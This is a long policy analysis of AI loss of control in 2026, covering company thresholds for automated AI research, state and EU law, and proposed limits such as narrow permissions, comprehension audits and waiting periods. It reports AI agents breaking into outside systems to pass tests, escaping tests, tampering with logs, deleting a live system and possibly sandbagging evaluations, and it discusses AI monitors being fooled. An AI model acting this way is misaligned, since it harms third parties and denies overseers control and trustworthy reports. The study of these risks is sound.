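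Engineers connect harms already seen more closely with loss of control. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies safety engineering to AI, describes loss of control as a process that unfolds over time and a system's everyday weaknesses as indicators of its health. Barrett and colleagues similarly look for causes in the whole system of people and machines. On this account, a company can discover weaknesses such as unread logs without forecasting superintelligence.

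Not every harm from AI is a precursor to loss of control. One test is whether fixing the present harm would also remove a condition for losing control.

| Present harm | Main cause | Shared with loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attack outside systems to pass a test | Goals that miss what people wanted, open access, weak monitoring | Yes, with the active form |
| A coding agent deletes a live system | Wider permissions than the task needs | Yes, with the active form |
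| Officials stop questioning an opaque risk score | Dependence on a system they don't understand | Yes, with the passive form |
| A medical tool fails in real hospitals | Tests that don't match real use | Partly, since such tests can also miss dangerous behaviour |
| An algorithm discriminates in hiring | Biased data or a badly chosen target | Mostly not, unless nobody can overrule it |
| Criminals use deepfakes for fraud | People using AI exactly as they intend | No |
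| Workers lose their jobs | Cheaper automation | Mostly not, unless nobody is left who could take the work back |

Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that the tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that wouldn't be available when a prediction was needed. Although the tool had no goals and didn't resist anyone, its failure resembles the test failures at AI laboratories, because its developers drew conclusions from conditions that didn't hold in use.

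Fraud and discrimination can be at least as urgent as harms that share causes with loss of control, but laws against them do little to keep AI under control. Narrow permissions, however, protect a database today and would also restrict a much more capable agent later. Luuk proposes limiting what agents may do and which secrets they can read, and argues that these limits matter at any level of capability.

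The precursor view is weak because it relies only on failures that people have noticed. The agents in this year's incidents were bad at hiding, so limits designed around them may not work against agents that are better at it. Nobody has run a closed research loop, so people still have to rely on arguments about the future, rather than past incidents, to decide where to limit one.

### How much do the 2026 incidents reveal?

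The sides in this debate explain the same incidents differently. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that security practitioners have largely blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions, while the AI safety community has largely seen a crisis of alignment and expects such incidents to become more common and more damaging as agents learn to reason covertly.

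The two mostly side with the security practitioners, but they don't think decades-old security methods are enough. They argue that known techniques would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that controlling more capable agents will require new ones. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" unhelpfully treats software as human. The objection is reasonable, but the word doesn't affect how hard an agent is to stop.

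The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the Hugging Face attack an early case of AI going rogue, but notes that the agents' weights never left OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could therefore stop them by stopping its own machines, which would not have worked if the agents had copied themselves elsewhere. Two weeks earlier, the foundation had published *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are almost inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. If that description is right, better precautions would make such accidents rarer but wouldn't end them.

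Agents at the AI Security Institute also misbehaved in runs with sound instructions, so carelessness doesn't explain everything. But the incidents are much better evidence that agents break rules to finish tasks than that any agent seeks lasting power.

### Would a warning come in time?

A warning helps only if people can respond before the danger arrives:

time from warning to danger > time to notice + time to respond

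Kapoor and Narayanan's continuity hypothesis is that dangerous behaviour will usually show up while it is still fairly harmless, and they think the incidents support it. The agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, yet the public reacted fiercely.

The speed of detection was less reassuring, since Anthropic missed its January case for months. The known incidents also come from agents that failed to hide, so they can't show how many others hid successfully. Anthropic's later scan of its transcripts makes a large number of hidden cases less likely at that company, at least for behaviour the scan could recognise.

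Response time is also a problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants had to handle a loss of control at a leading laboratory. The institute concluded that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models can do.

The answer also depends heavily on whether AI progress could jump suddenly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This argument has some force, because slow adoption by hospitals and factories gives people time to adapt to AI in those places, but much less time to adapt to a system that becomes dangerous inside the laboratory that built it.

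### Can limits be loosened later?

Someone who expects a limit to be temporary can accept it on weaker evidence. In the earlier example, stopping the agents wasted 90 if the optimist was right. Suppose the laboratory instead waits a year, which costs only 10 and reveals who was right. Waiting is then better if:

900 × *q* > 10 × (1 − *q*)

The limit is now justified if the pessimist has at least about a 1% chance of being right, compared with 9% before. This holds only if a reassuring result arrives within the year and the regulator then lifts the limit.

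Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments give up powers so readily. They ask people who favour extraordinary measures to say where they would stop, whether at restrictions on open models, approval for every new model, or controls on where researchers may travel. If nobody can answer, Kapoor and Narayanan expect the demands to keep growing. Their own historical examples are mixed. The encryption controls ended, though only after a long fight, whereas Americans accepted the wider surveillance that followed terrorist attacks with dynamite.

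Critics of precaution worry that limits will never be lifted. The automatic triggers that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose are meant to solve this problem by relaxing the rules when AI progress slows. But slow progress doesn't prove that AI is safe, so the rules might relax too early. Limits can also erode after a few years without an accident, as other safeguards do. Defenders of precaution therefore have to worry that limits will disappear under pressure.

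### How people have changed their positions

The clearest change in position has come from the evidence-first side. Kapoor and Narayanan now say they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test AI, before wide release. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. They now consider it plausible that AI will give attackers an advantage over defenders, and want urgent action even though they aren't certain.

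Their proposals have changed accordingly. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they see standards for how companies are run as a key way to "pace the frontier", a phrase from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Franzen, Amodei warned that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. They still think that spending on controlling agents will do more good than spending on aligning them, and they still reject the idea that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They want governments to identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and defend against each.

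Most people who already feared loss of control have become more insistent. Futrelle (2026) concludes in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively. The Institute for Security and Technology lists the Hugging Face attack as the first real indication on its scale of warning levels, which runs from normal operation to a fundamental failure of control. OpenAI has also moved towards accepting limits. After the attack, it said it must keep its safeguards ahead of the risks, "including pacing capabilities when needed".

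People who otherwise disagree widely about AI now support better monitoring, tighter permissions and liability for companies, but they have not agreed on whether to limit capability itself. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that, with enough investment, methods of control can keep up with more capable agents. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want governments to be ready to halt development if those methods fall behind.

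## How are the limits defined, and can anyone tell when one is crossed?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set a capability threshold for automated AI research, which is the level of ability or speed of progress at which the company says it will act. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have also passed rules related to loss of control, but these rules mostly let the companies choose the level.

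### What the companies measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework last revised in July, sets a limit that is crossed if either of two conditions is met. The first is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. For the second, the company must "observe or expect" AI progress twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

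Doubling the rate of progress means squaring the yearly gain, as Anthropic's own example shows. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the gain would be:

9 × 9 = 81

If computing power still triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. A company could therefore double its researchers' productivity and remain well short of the threshold. Anthropic (2026) changed the policy's wording in April because readers could have taken the earlier version to mean productivity.

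The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant". It is "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels, one for speed and one for ability.

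| Threshold | Level set | What the company says will follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Double the rate of progress, or models that can replace all researchers and engineers | Fuller logging, security research, alignment assessments, published risk reports |
| OpenAI, High | A capable assistant for every researcher | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
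| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Stronger security and a safety review, including for large internal deployments |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Models that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with stricter security |

A company progressing at twice its old speed would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's Critical level. Whether it met Google DeepMind's would depend on what "substantially" means. OpenAI's High level is much lower than any of these. When OpenAI gave a model that rating for the first time this year, it therefore meant that the model was a very good assistant, not that it was close to building its own successors.

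Only OpenAI's Critical level comes with a promise to stop. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It dropped this commitment, arguing that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

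The second list is much more demanding. A developer that had reached the threshold would have to make a strong argument that nobody, including its own chief executive and foreign states that stole its models, could use them to cause a catastrophe. It would also have to show that the models were unlikely to cause one on their own. AI systems might by then be doing much of the safety analysis, so the argument would have to account for the possibility that they had manipulated the evidence.

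### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Its models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR noted.

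METR accepted the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. Its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field persuaded METR. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all the research itself.

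Anthropic's next risk report, published on August 14, covered the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident of this than before.

The private version, which METR read, was less reassuring. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures.

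That is only 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure the speed of AI progress that precisely. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore a defensible reading of the private figures, but the public could not tell from it how close the company was. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called the early-warning threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

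Anthropic made the announcement in documents for investors. When it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on how fast it was progressing overall and on the models it expected to build, not on anything its existing models had done. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

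One day before that filing, Anthropic published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety document is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going. But someone who read only the safety document would have misunderstood the company's position.

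Whether Anthropic had also met the threshold on observed progress is disputed. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it had. The policy's wording leaves room for doubt, because Anthropic has to compare its progress with both the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much and the pace it would expect now without AI's help. METR estimates progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace, which is roughly double. But if METR is right about AI's share of the acceleration, the pace without AI would now be about 1.2 times the earlier one, and progress would have to reach 2.4 to be double that. Anthropic didn't have to settle the question because it relied on expected progress instead.

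So far, the announcement has had few visible consequences. The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy page, updated on December 2, still lists the July version as current (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the planned measures were not new, since the company had launched its ambitious security projects by April.

The most relevant measure for loss of control is a plan to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The plan is meant to address a danger described in Anthropic's filing, that the company may lose track of some of its own processes until no person or group can easily understand and control them. The plan would help, but it relies on AI monitors, and some of the monitors Anthropic tried this year accepted a misbehaving model's account of what it was doing.

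### Why better tests won't settle it

A test stops being informative once models can do nearly everything in it. The Decoder reports that METR used 228 tasks to estimate the length of job that models can handle, and only five of those tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach the range where METR considered its estimates unreliable. Harder tasks would help for a while, but they are expensive to write, and someone has to spend days doing each one to measure how long it takes.

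If a model recognised a test of research ability and did badly on purpose, its low score would be weak evidence of how close it was to the threshold. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its case the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The speed of a company's progress is harder for a model to fake. To make progress look slow, models would have to hold back in their everyday work too, which would actually slow the research. But progress takes time to measure. If a company needs a year of results to confirm that its pace has doubled, by then it has made what used to be two years of progress, and the models it was worried about are already in use.

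Anthropic's policy allows it to act on what it expects, because a company that waits for proof will usually be late. The drawback is that outsiders can check an observed trend, at least in principle, but not a forecast unless they see what it is based on. Anthropic redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment, and Zinner adds that the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

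Even evaluators with privileged access depend heavily on the company whose model they are assessing. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee, all provided by Anthropic. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. It wrote the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

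The autumn assessment went much deeper. Brinsa points out that one especially useful detail was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. People outside see only the launches, and some models never launch. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's worry about helping competitors is reasonable, because evidence that AI is speeding up research may well describe how to do it. It is less clear why a government auditor bound to secrecy could not see that evidence.

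Bollinger and colleagues found that people who try to detect loss of control from public information also lack access to much of the most revealing evidence, such as a model's internal activity logs, because it belongs to the companies. Open sources can therefore only complement inside access.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) want governments to consider requiring companies to report a standard set of indicators to officials and outside auditors. Some would show whether a runaway acceleration is likely, such as how a company divides its spending among staff, experiments and AI workers. Others would show whether one has begun, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces. A third group would cover oversight, including how the company decides to deploy its research agents more widely and what incidents they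 have caused. The proposal carries some weight because its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, as well as longstanding critics of the companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish several such indicators, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) observes that neither company has proposed a value at which any of them would cross a limit. When Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research, nobody outside the company could tell whether 26% was acceptable, or whether 50% would be.

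### A precise line or the right one

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about this problem, conducted in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

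The interviewees were split on whether governments should set "red lines", which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response when someone crosses them. Almost all preferred measures that would make companies more transparent. The difficulty, according to one researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, is that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion in capability that people fear.

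The share of code that AI writes is easy to count. At Anthropic, it rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. A regulator who had drawn a red line at 50% would have known when the company crossed it. But people were still choosing the research questions and approving the results, so the line would have forced a response at a point with no special connection to losing control. A rule against "self-improvement that people can no longer steer" describes the danger exactly, but people could argue about whether that had happened until it was too late to act.

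Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, is a compromise. The pace of progress is more closely related to the danger than the amount of code is, and "double" is a definite number. But the 1.97 case shows that a definite number can be hard to apply, and a laboratory can also lose control of research that is moving slowly.

The interviews are limited evidence. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, ten of them through referrals or professional contacts, so people already interested in the subject are probably overrepresented. An AI model sorted some of the answers into categories. The interviews took place before the acceleration and the break-ins of 2026, which could have changed participants' views in either direction.

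Rules can also fail to prevent the danger even when companies follow them to the letter. A group of scientists from China and the West agreed in 2024 that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A laboratory could comply by having an employee approve each change without reading it. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless, and they cite evidence that understanding is declining. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that people were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of research done by models, and that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In randomised experiments with developers learning a new programming library, using AI impaired their grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code.

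Bodkin and colleagues would therefore test the researchers instead of the models. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the team responsible. The team has to explain it without AI assistance, as a student defends a thesis. If the team fails, it must stop developing that work, and any release that depends on it, until it has fixed the problem. Repeated failures would lead to wider suspensions.

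This is one of the few proposed limits that directly addresses passive loss of control. It also doesn't depend on forecasts or on benchmarks that stop being useful as models improve. Its main weakness is that auditors would not expect a team to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably. A team could pass by explaining every step of the training and still be wrong about what the resulting model would do. The audits also rely on sampling, so they are better at finding a general decline in understanding than at catching a single important change.

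Seventeen of the 25 researchers interviewed expected the systems best at coding and research to be increasingly reserved for use inside companies or governments. The most common reason was that releasing them would help competitors. Another was that computing power is scarce. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of it might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. Others expected companies to release such systems because companies need revenue to satisfy investors. If the majority is right, a law that applies only when a company releases a model will not cover the systems most likely to build their own successors.

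### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly covers internal use. A company has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a new model. But large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks that covers the risks of using models internally, such as a model getting around its oversight. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks.

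The same law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The break-ins of 2026 hurt nobody, so they would not qualify on that ground. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during a hacking test, which might meet this definition, but OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it does.

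New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor might have noticed the difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report without the company having to invite METR in.

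Chan and colleagues judge that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. California's SB 53 does not specify the indicators. It requires developers to consider what their models do when used internally, but lets them decide what to measure and what level is too high. A company's own threshold also does not automatically have legal force. Anthropic describes its compliance with SB 53 in a document separate from its voluntary policy, so meeting the threshold in that policy does not by itself trigger any duty under the law.

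China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, is guidance, not binding law. Its principles include preventing loss of control, and it asks developers to keep final decisions with people. It grades a system's risk by its setting, capability and scale of use. A research agent inside a company's laboratory could score high on capability but low on scale, even though it might be the company's most dangerous system.

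The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess. Signatories also set their own risk levels in advance and decide which are acceptable. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

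Whether any of this applies to a model before its release is disputed. The Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" on models that are not yet on the market. Some lawyers argue that it therefore does not cover the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic from which agents escaped. Their case is strongest for models that a company never meant to release, including the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, and weaker for a model that was already on sale when the company tested it again.

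The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents broke into real companies, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an escape fits that definition poorly. The Commission could more plausibly rely on the duty to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. It could also cite a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, that exempts a company's own use of a model only if that use is not essential to providing a product and does not affect people's rights. A company whose agents lead a quarter of the research behind its next product would struggle to argue that their use is not essential. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month.

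## What should happen at the limit, and can it be enforced?

When Anthropic reached its threshold in November, it did not have to stop anything. A limit protects people only if someone acts when it is reached, and the proposed actions range from withholding a password to attacking a rival country's data centres. Each aims to block a different condition for losing control. Its success depends on whether outsiders can verify it, whether it still works if one developer refuses to take part, and whether it takes effect before the danger arrives.

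| Response | Condition it aims to block | Can outsiders verify it? | Does it work if one developer refuses? | Is it fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions and guarded secrets | Opportunity | Mostly | Partly, since possible targets can protect themselves | Yes, if already in place |
| Human approval of each successor | A closed research loop | Yes, with outside records | No | Yes, because the process waits |
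| Comprehension audits | Approval without understanding | Yes | No | Only for gradual decline |
| Waiting period for new models | Runaway speed | Yes, with evaluators inside | No | Depends on its length |
| Verified global pause | Rising capability | Not yet | No | No agreement is in sight |
| US federal law | Several, depending on the bill | Yes, with inspectors | Yes, within US jurisdiction | Probably not |
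| Threatened sabotage | A state's race for superintelligence | Only by spying or inspection | Yes, in principle | Only if rivals notice in time |

### Limiting permissions and knowledge

Luuk argues that governments should restrict what AI agents can do and know before restricting how intelligent those agents are. He wants audits of every action available to an AI system with access to infrastructure, and separate, hardware-backed approvals for critical actions. He also proposes that developers limit their systems to giving advice by default, and that operators reintroduce delays into digital processes that now run instantly.

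These barriers also limit what an agent can gain by persuading one employee to help it. They are weakest against actions that finish before anyone can respond, such as high-speed financial transfers.

To limit knowledge, Luuk would filter training data and divide secrets so that no agent can read them all. His evidence for this is weaker. In his simulations, a superintelligent searcher that started with 70% of the relevant knowledge needed 12 or 13 units of time to finish, while one that started with 10% finished a purely digital search in 10.5. The searches also differed in other ways, including the share of dead ends, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. Withholding knowledge is also hard to combine with automated research, because an agent can't improve a laboratory's training methods without knowing them.

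Luuk rejects limits on intelligence. If AI improves itself quickly, he argues, nobody can reduce a running system's intelligence fast enough. If it improves slowly, limits on control and knowledge also have time to work. But a rule against training the next model takes effect before that model exists, so it doesn't require anyone to react quickly to a running system. Luuk's own simulations also show that less intelligent searchers take much longer. He is more convincing when he points out that a less intelligent agent can still do great damage if it has the right permissions.

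Permissions are easier to verify than most limits because an auditor can list them and test the barriers without estimating how intelligent the agent is. A bank or power company can also restrict permissions to protect itself when an AI developer won't cooperate. Permissions are harder to restrict in research laboratories, where agents need broad access to be useful, and Luuk expects commercial pressure to weaken any approval requirement that slows them down.

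### Approving the next model

Guarding a power station does not stop AI systems from building their own successors. To address that risk, Ginns and colleagues would require a person to approve the creation or promotion of every successor model. They were writing about a proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

The research agents would work in isolation and act only through a checkpoint that records everything they do. Routine experiments could run at full speed. A change that is harder to reverse, such as a new way of training or testing the next model, would need a written justification and human approval. Models from two different providers would monitor the work, and an outside panel would oversee the company.

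The design's most useful feature is that research is easier to stop than to restart. Any monitor could freeze the research immediately, but only a person on the outside panel could release it, so the company couldn't overrule a freeze to meet a deadline. People would only need to refuse permission until they were satisfied, not react as quickly as AI does.

Ginns and colleagues tested the design on paper against five hypothetical incidents, each modelled on behaviour researchers had seen in experiments. It would have stopped three before they took effect. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since the designers ran the exercise themselves and no laboratory has tried the system. A copy of the records held outside the company would let others check compliance. But the design needs a competitor to supply one of the monitors and a new government body to oversee the arrangement, and a company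 could decline both unless the law required them.

The person who approves a successor may not understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which address this weakness by having researchers explain their work to auditors without AI help. An audit would cover a whole contribution, such as a new dataset or a finding from hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted the result would answer for all of it. Somebody on the team would have to understand each key part, though no single person would have to know everything. If teams failed repeatedly, the company would have to withdraw the affected releases.

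Bodkin and colleagues support the proposal with data from leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code has risen while reviewers write fewer comments per line. The comment rate is far lower for accounts that run fleets of agents. Better code may need less discussion, so fewer comments don't prove that people understand less. A 1996 experiment supports the proposal more directly, since people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. The prospect of an audit might therefore improve understanding even in teams that auditors never visit.

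The audits have a precedent in nuclear power, where regulators certify the knowledge of people who run plants, though the principles behind a reactor are much better understood than those behind a large AI model. The audits would be poor protection against a fast takeoff, because if research went ten times as fast, auditors would need about ten times as many meetings to examine the same share of it.

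### How much would a waiting period slow the loop?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit "to prevent full recursive self-improvement". After a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait before using that model to improve the next one. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days.

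Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, during which it may still use the model for safety and security work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei said the wait could get longer over time.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks a 14-day wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI to the level he fears. Waiting 14 days at each generation would delay that by at most 84 days, while waiting 90 days each time would delay it by about a year and a half.

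A fixed wait matters more as the loop speeds up, however. Suppose that each new generation needs the help of the previous one. Then:

generations per year = 365 ÷ (days to build the next model + days of waiting)

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 3.8 |

If each model takes 120 days to develop, the 14-day wait slows development by only a tenth. In a loop that produced a model every week, it would cut the number of generations by two thirds, and a 90-day wait would cut it by more than nine tenths. The rule would therefore slow development only slightly now and most in a fast takeoff. The real effect would be smaller, because a company could keep older models working on the next generation during the wait and could try to make each generation a bigger step.

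The wait also has to be long enough for a useful assessment. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not 14. Unless an outsider can extend the wait, the company can start using the model when the wait ends, even if the tests go badly.

### Should one company slow down alone?

Anthropic gave up more in its other voluntary measures. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks, which Amodei said no particular incident had caused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also stopped general releases of new frontier models. The training delay postpones a more capable model. The release pause mainly protects the public from misuse and does little about agents inside the company, where unreleased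 models can still run.

These steps are in tension with Anthropic's decision in February to drop a commitment that might have required it to pause alone. It feared that doing so would let less careful developers set the pace. In June, Anthropic added that one laboratory could pause immediately but would accomplish much less than a group, because the pause would change which company led without starting the wider deliberation that a slowdown should allow.

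The short leads between developers support the company's worry. Parekh relays Amodei's estimate that the leading American laboratories are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of such a lead over China, and perhaps half of a three-month lead over an American competitor. A company could absorb a few such delays, but an open-ended pause would soon erase its lead.

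The best argument for acting alone is that a company has more control over the danger from its own agents than over any other. When OpenAI halted its tests and paused training in July, it removed an immediate risk without asking any competitor to agree. The financial cost may also be bearable. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay, although investors might react differently to a year-long pause.

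So a company has good reason to stop on its own when its systems are misbehaving, but much less reason to expect that stopping will slow the industry. Amodei believes that good practices spread because competitors copy them to attract staff. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race by racing itself. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger.

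Critics also object to letting Anthropic decide. Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was then winning the race it wanted to slow. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company's June warning came days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing doesn't prove a motive, and a rule can be sound even if its proposer benefits. But Anthropic calls its new measures experiments and has already dropped one commitment, so outsiders shouldn't rely on the measures lasting.

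### A pause that everyone can check

In June, Anthropic proposed that the world have the option of a pause. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had done so. They would also have to agree in advance what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic expected to slow down or stop if such a system existed and other leading developers verifiably did the same.

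Amodei's recent statements are harder to reconcile. In his November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that he would support a pause if it were verifiable and included China. That condition explains why he considers a pause infeasible now, but not why a pause that met it would be undesirable, unless he was thinking only of one that left China out.

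Verification is the main obstacle to enforcing a limit. Anthropic notes that a company can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and that the equipment used for training has many innocent uses. Whoever secretly continues while others stop could also take the lead. Countries have built inspection systems for weapons, including for the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but the methods and trust took decades to develop.

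A pause on large training runs would be the easiest kind to check, because the runs need big data centres. But researchers or AI agents could keep finding better algorithms with smaller experiments, so the next model after the pause might improve on the last by much more than usual. Preventing this would mean inspecting the research itself, which companies and governments guard closely.

Ginns and colleagues also believe that a moratorium works only if every leading developer joins. They see no such agreement coming, so they designed a way to supervise self-improvement. The two approaches are compatible, since inspectors checking a later pause would want to see each company's records and approvals, among other things.

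### The proposals in Congress

A law can bind developers that would refuse to act voluntarily. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three American proposals, none of which Congress has passed. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in force.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator could still block a model, but it would have to argue each case, and companies would not know beforehand exactly what they had to achieve. The Act is therefore closer to weighing risks case by case than to setting a boundary condition.

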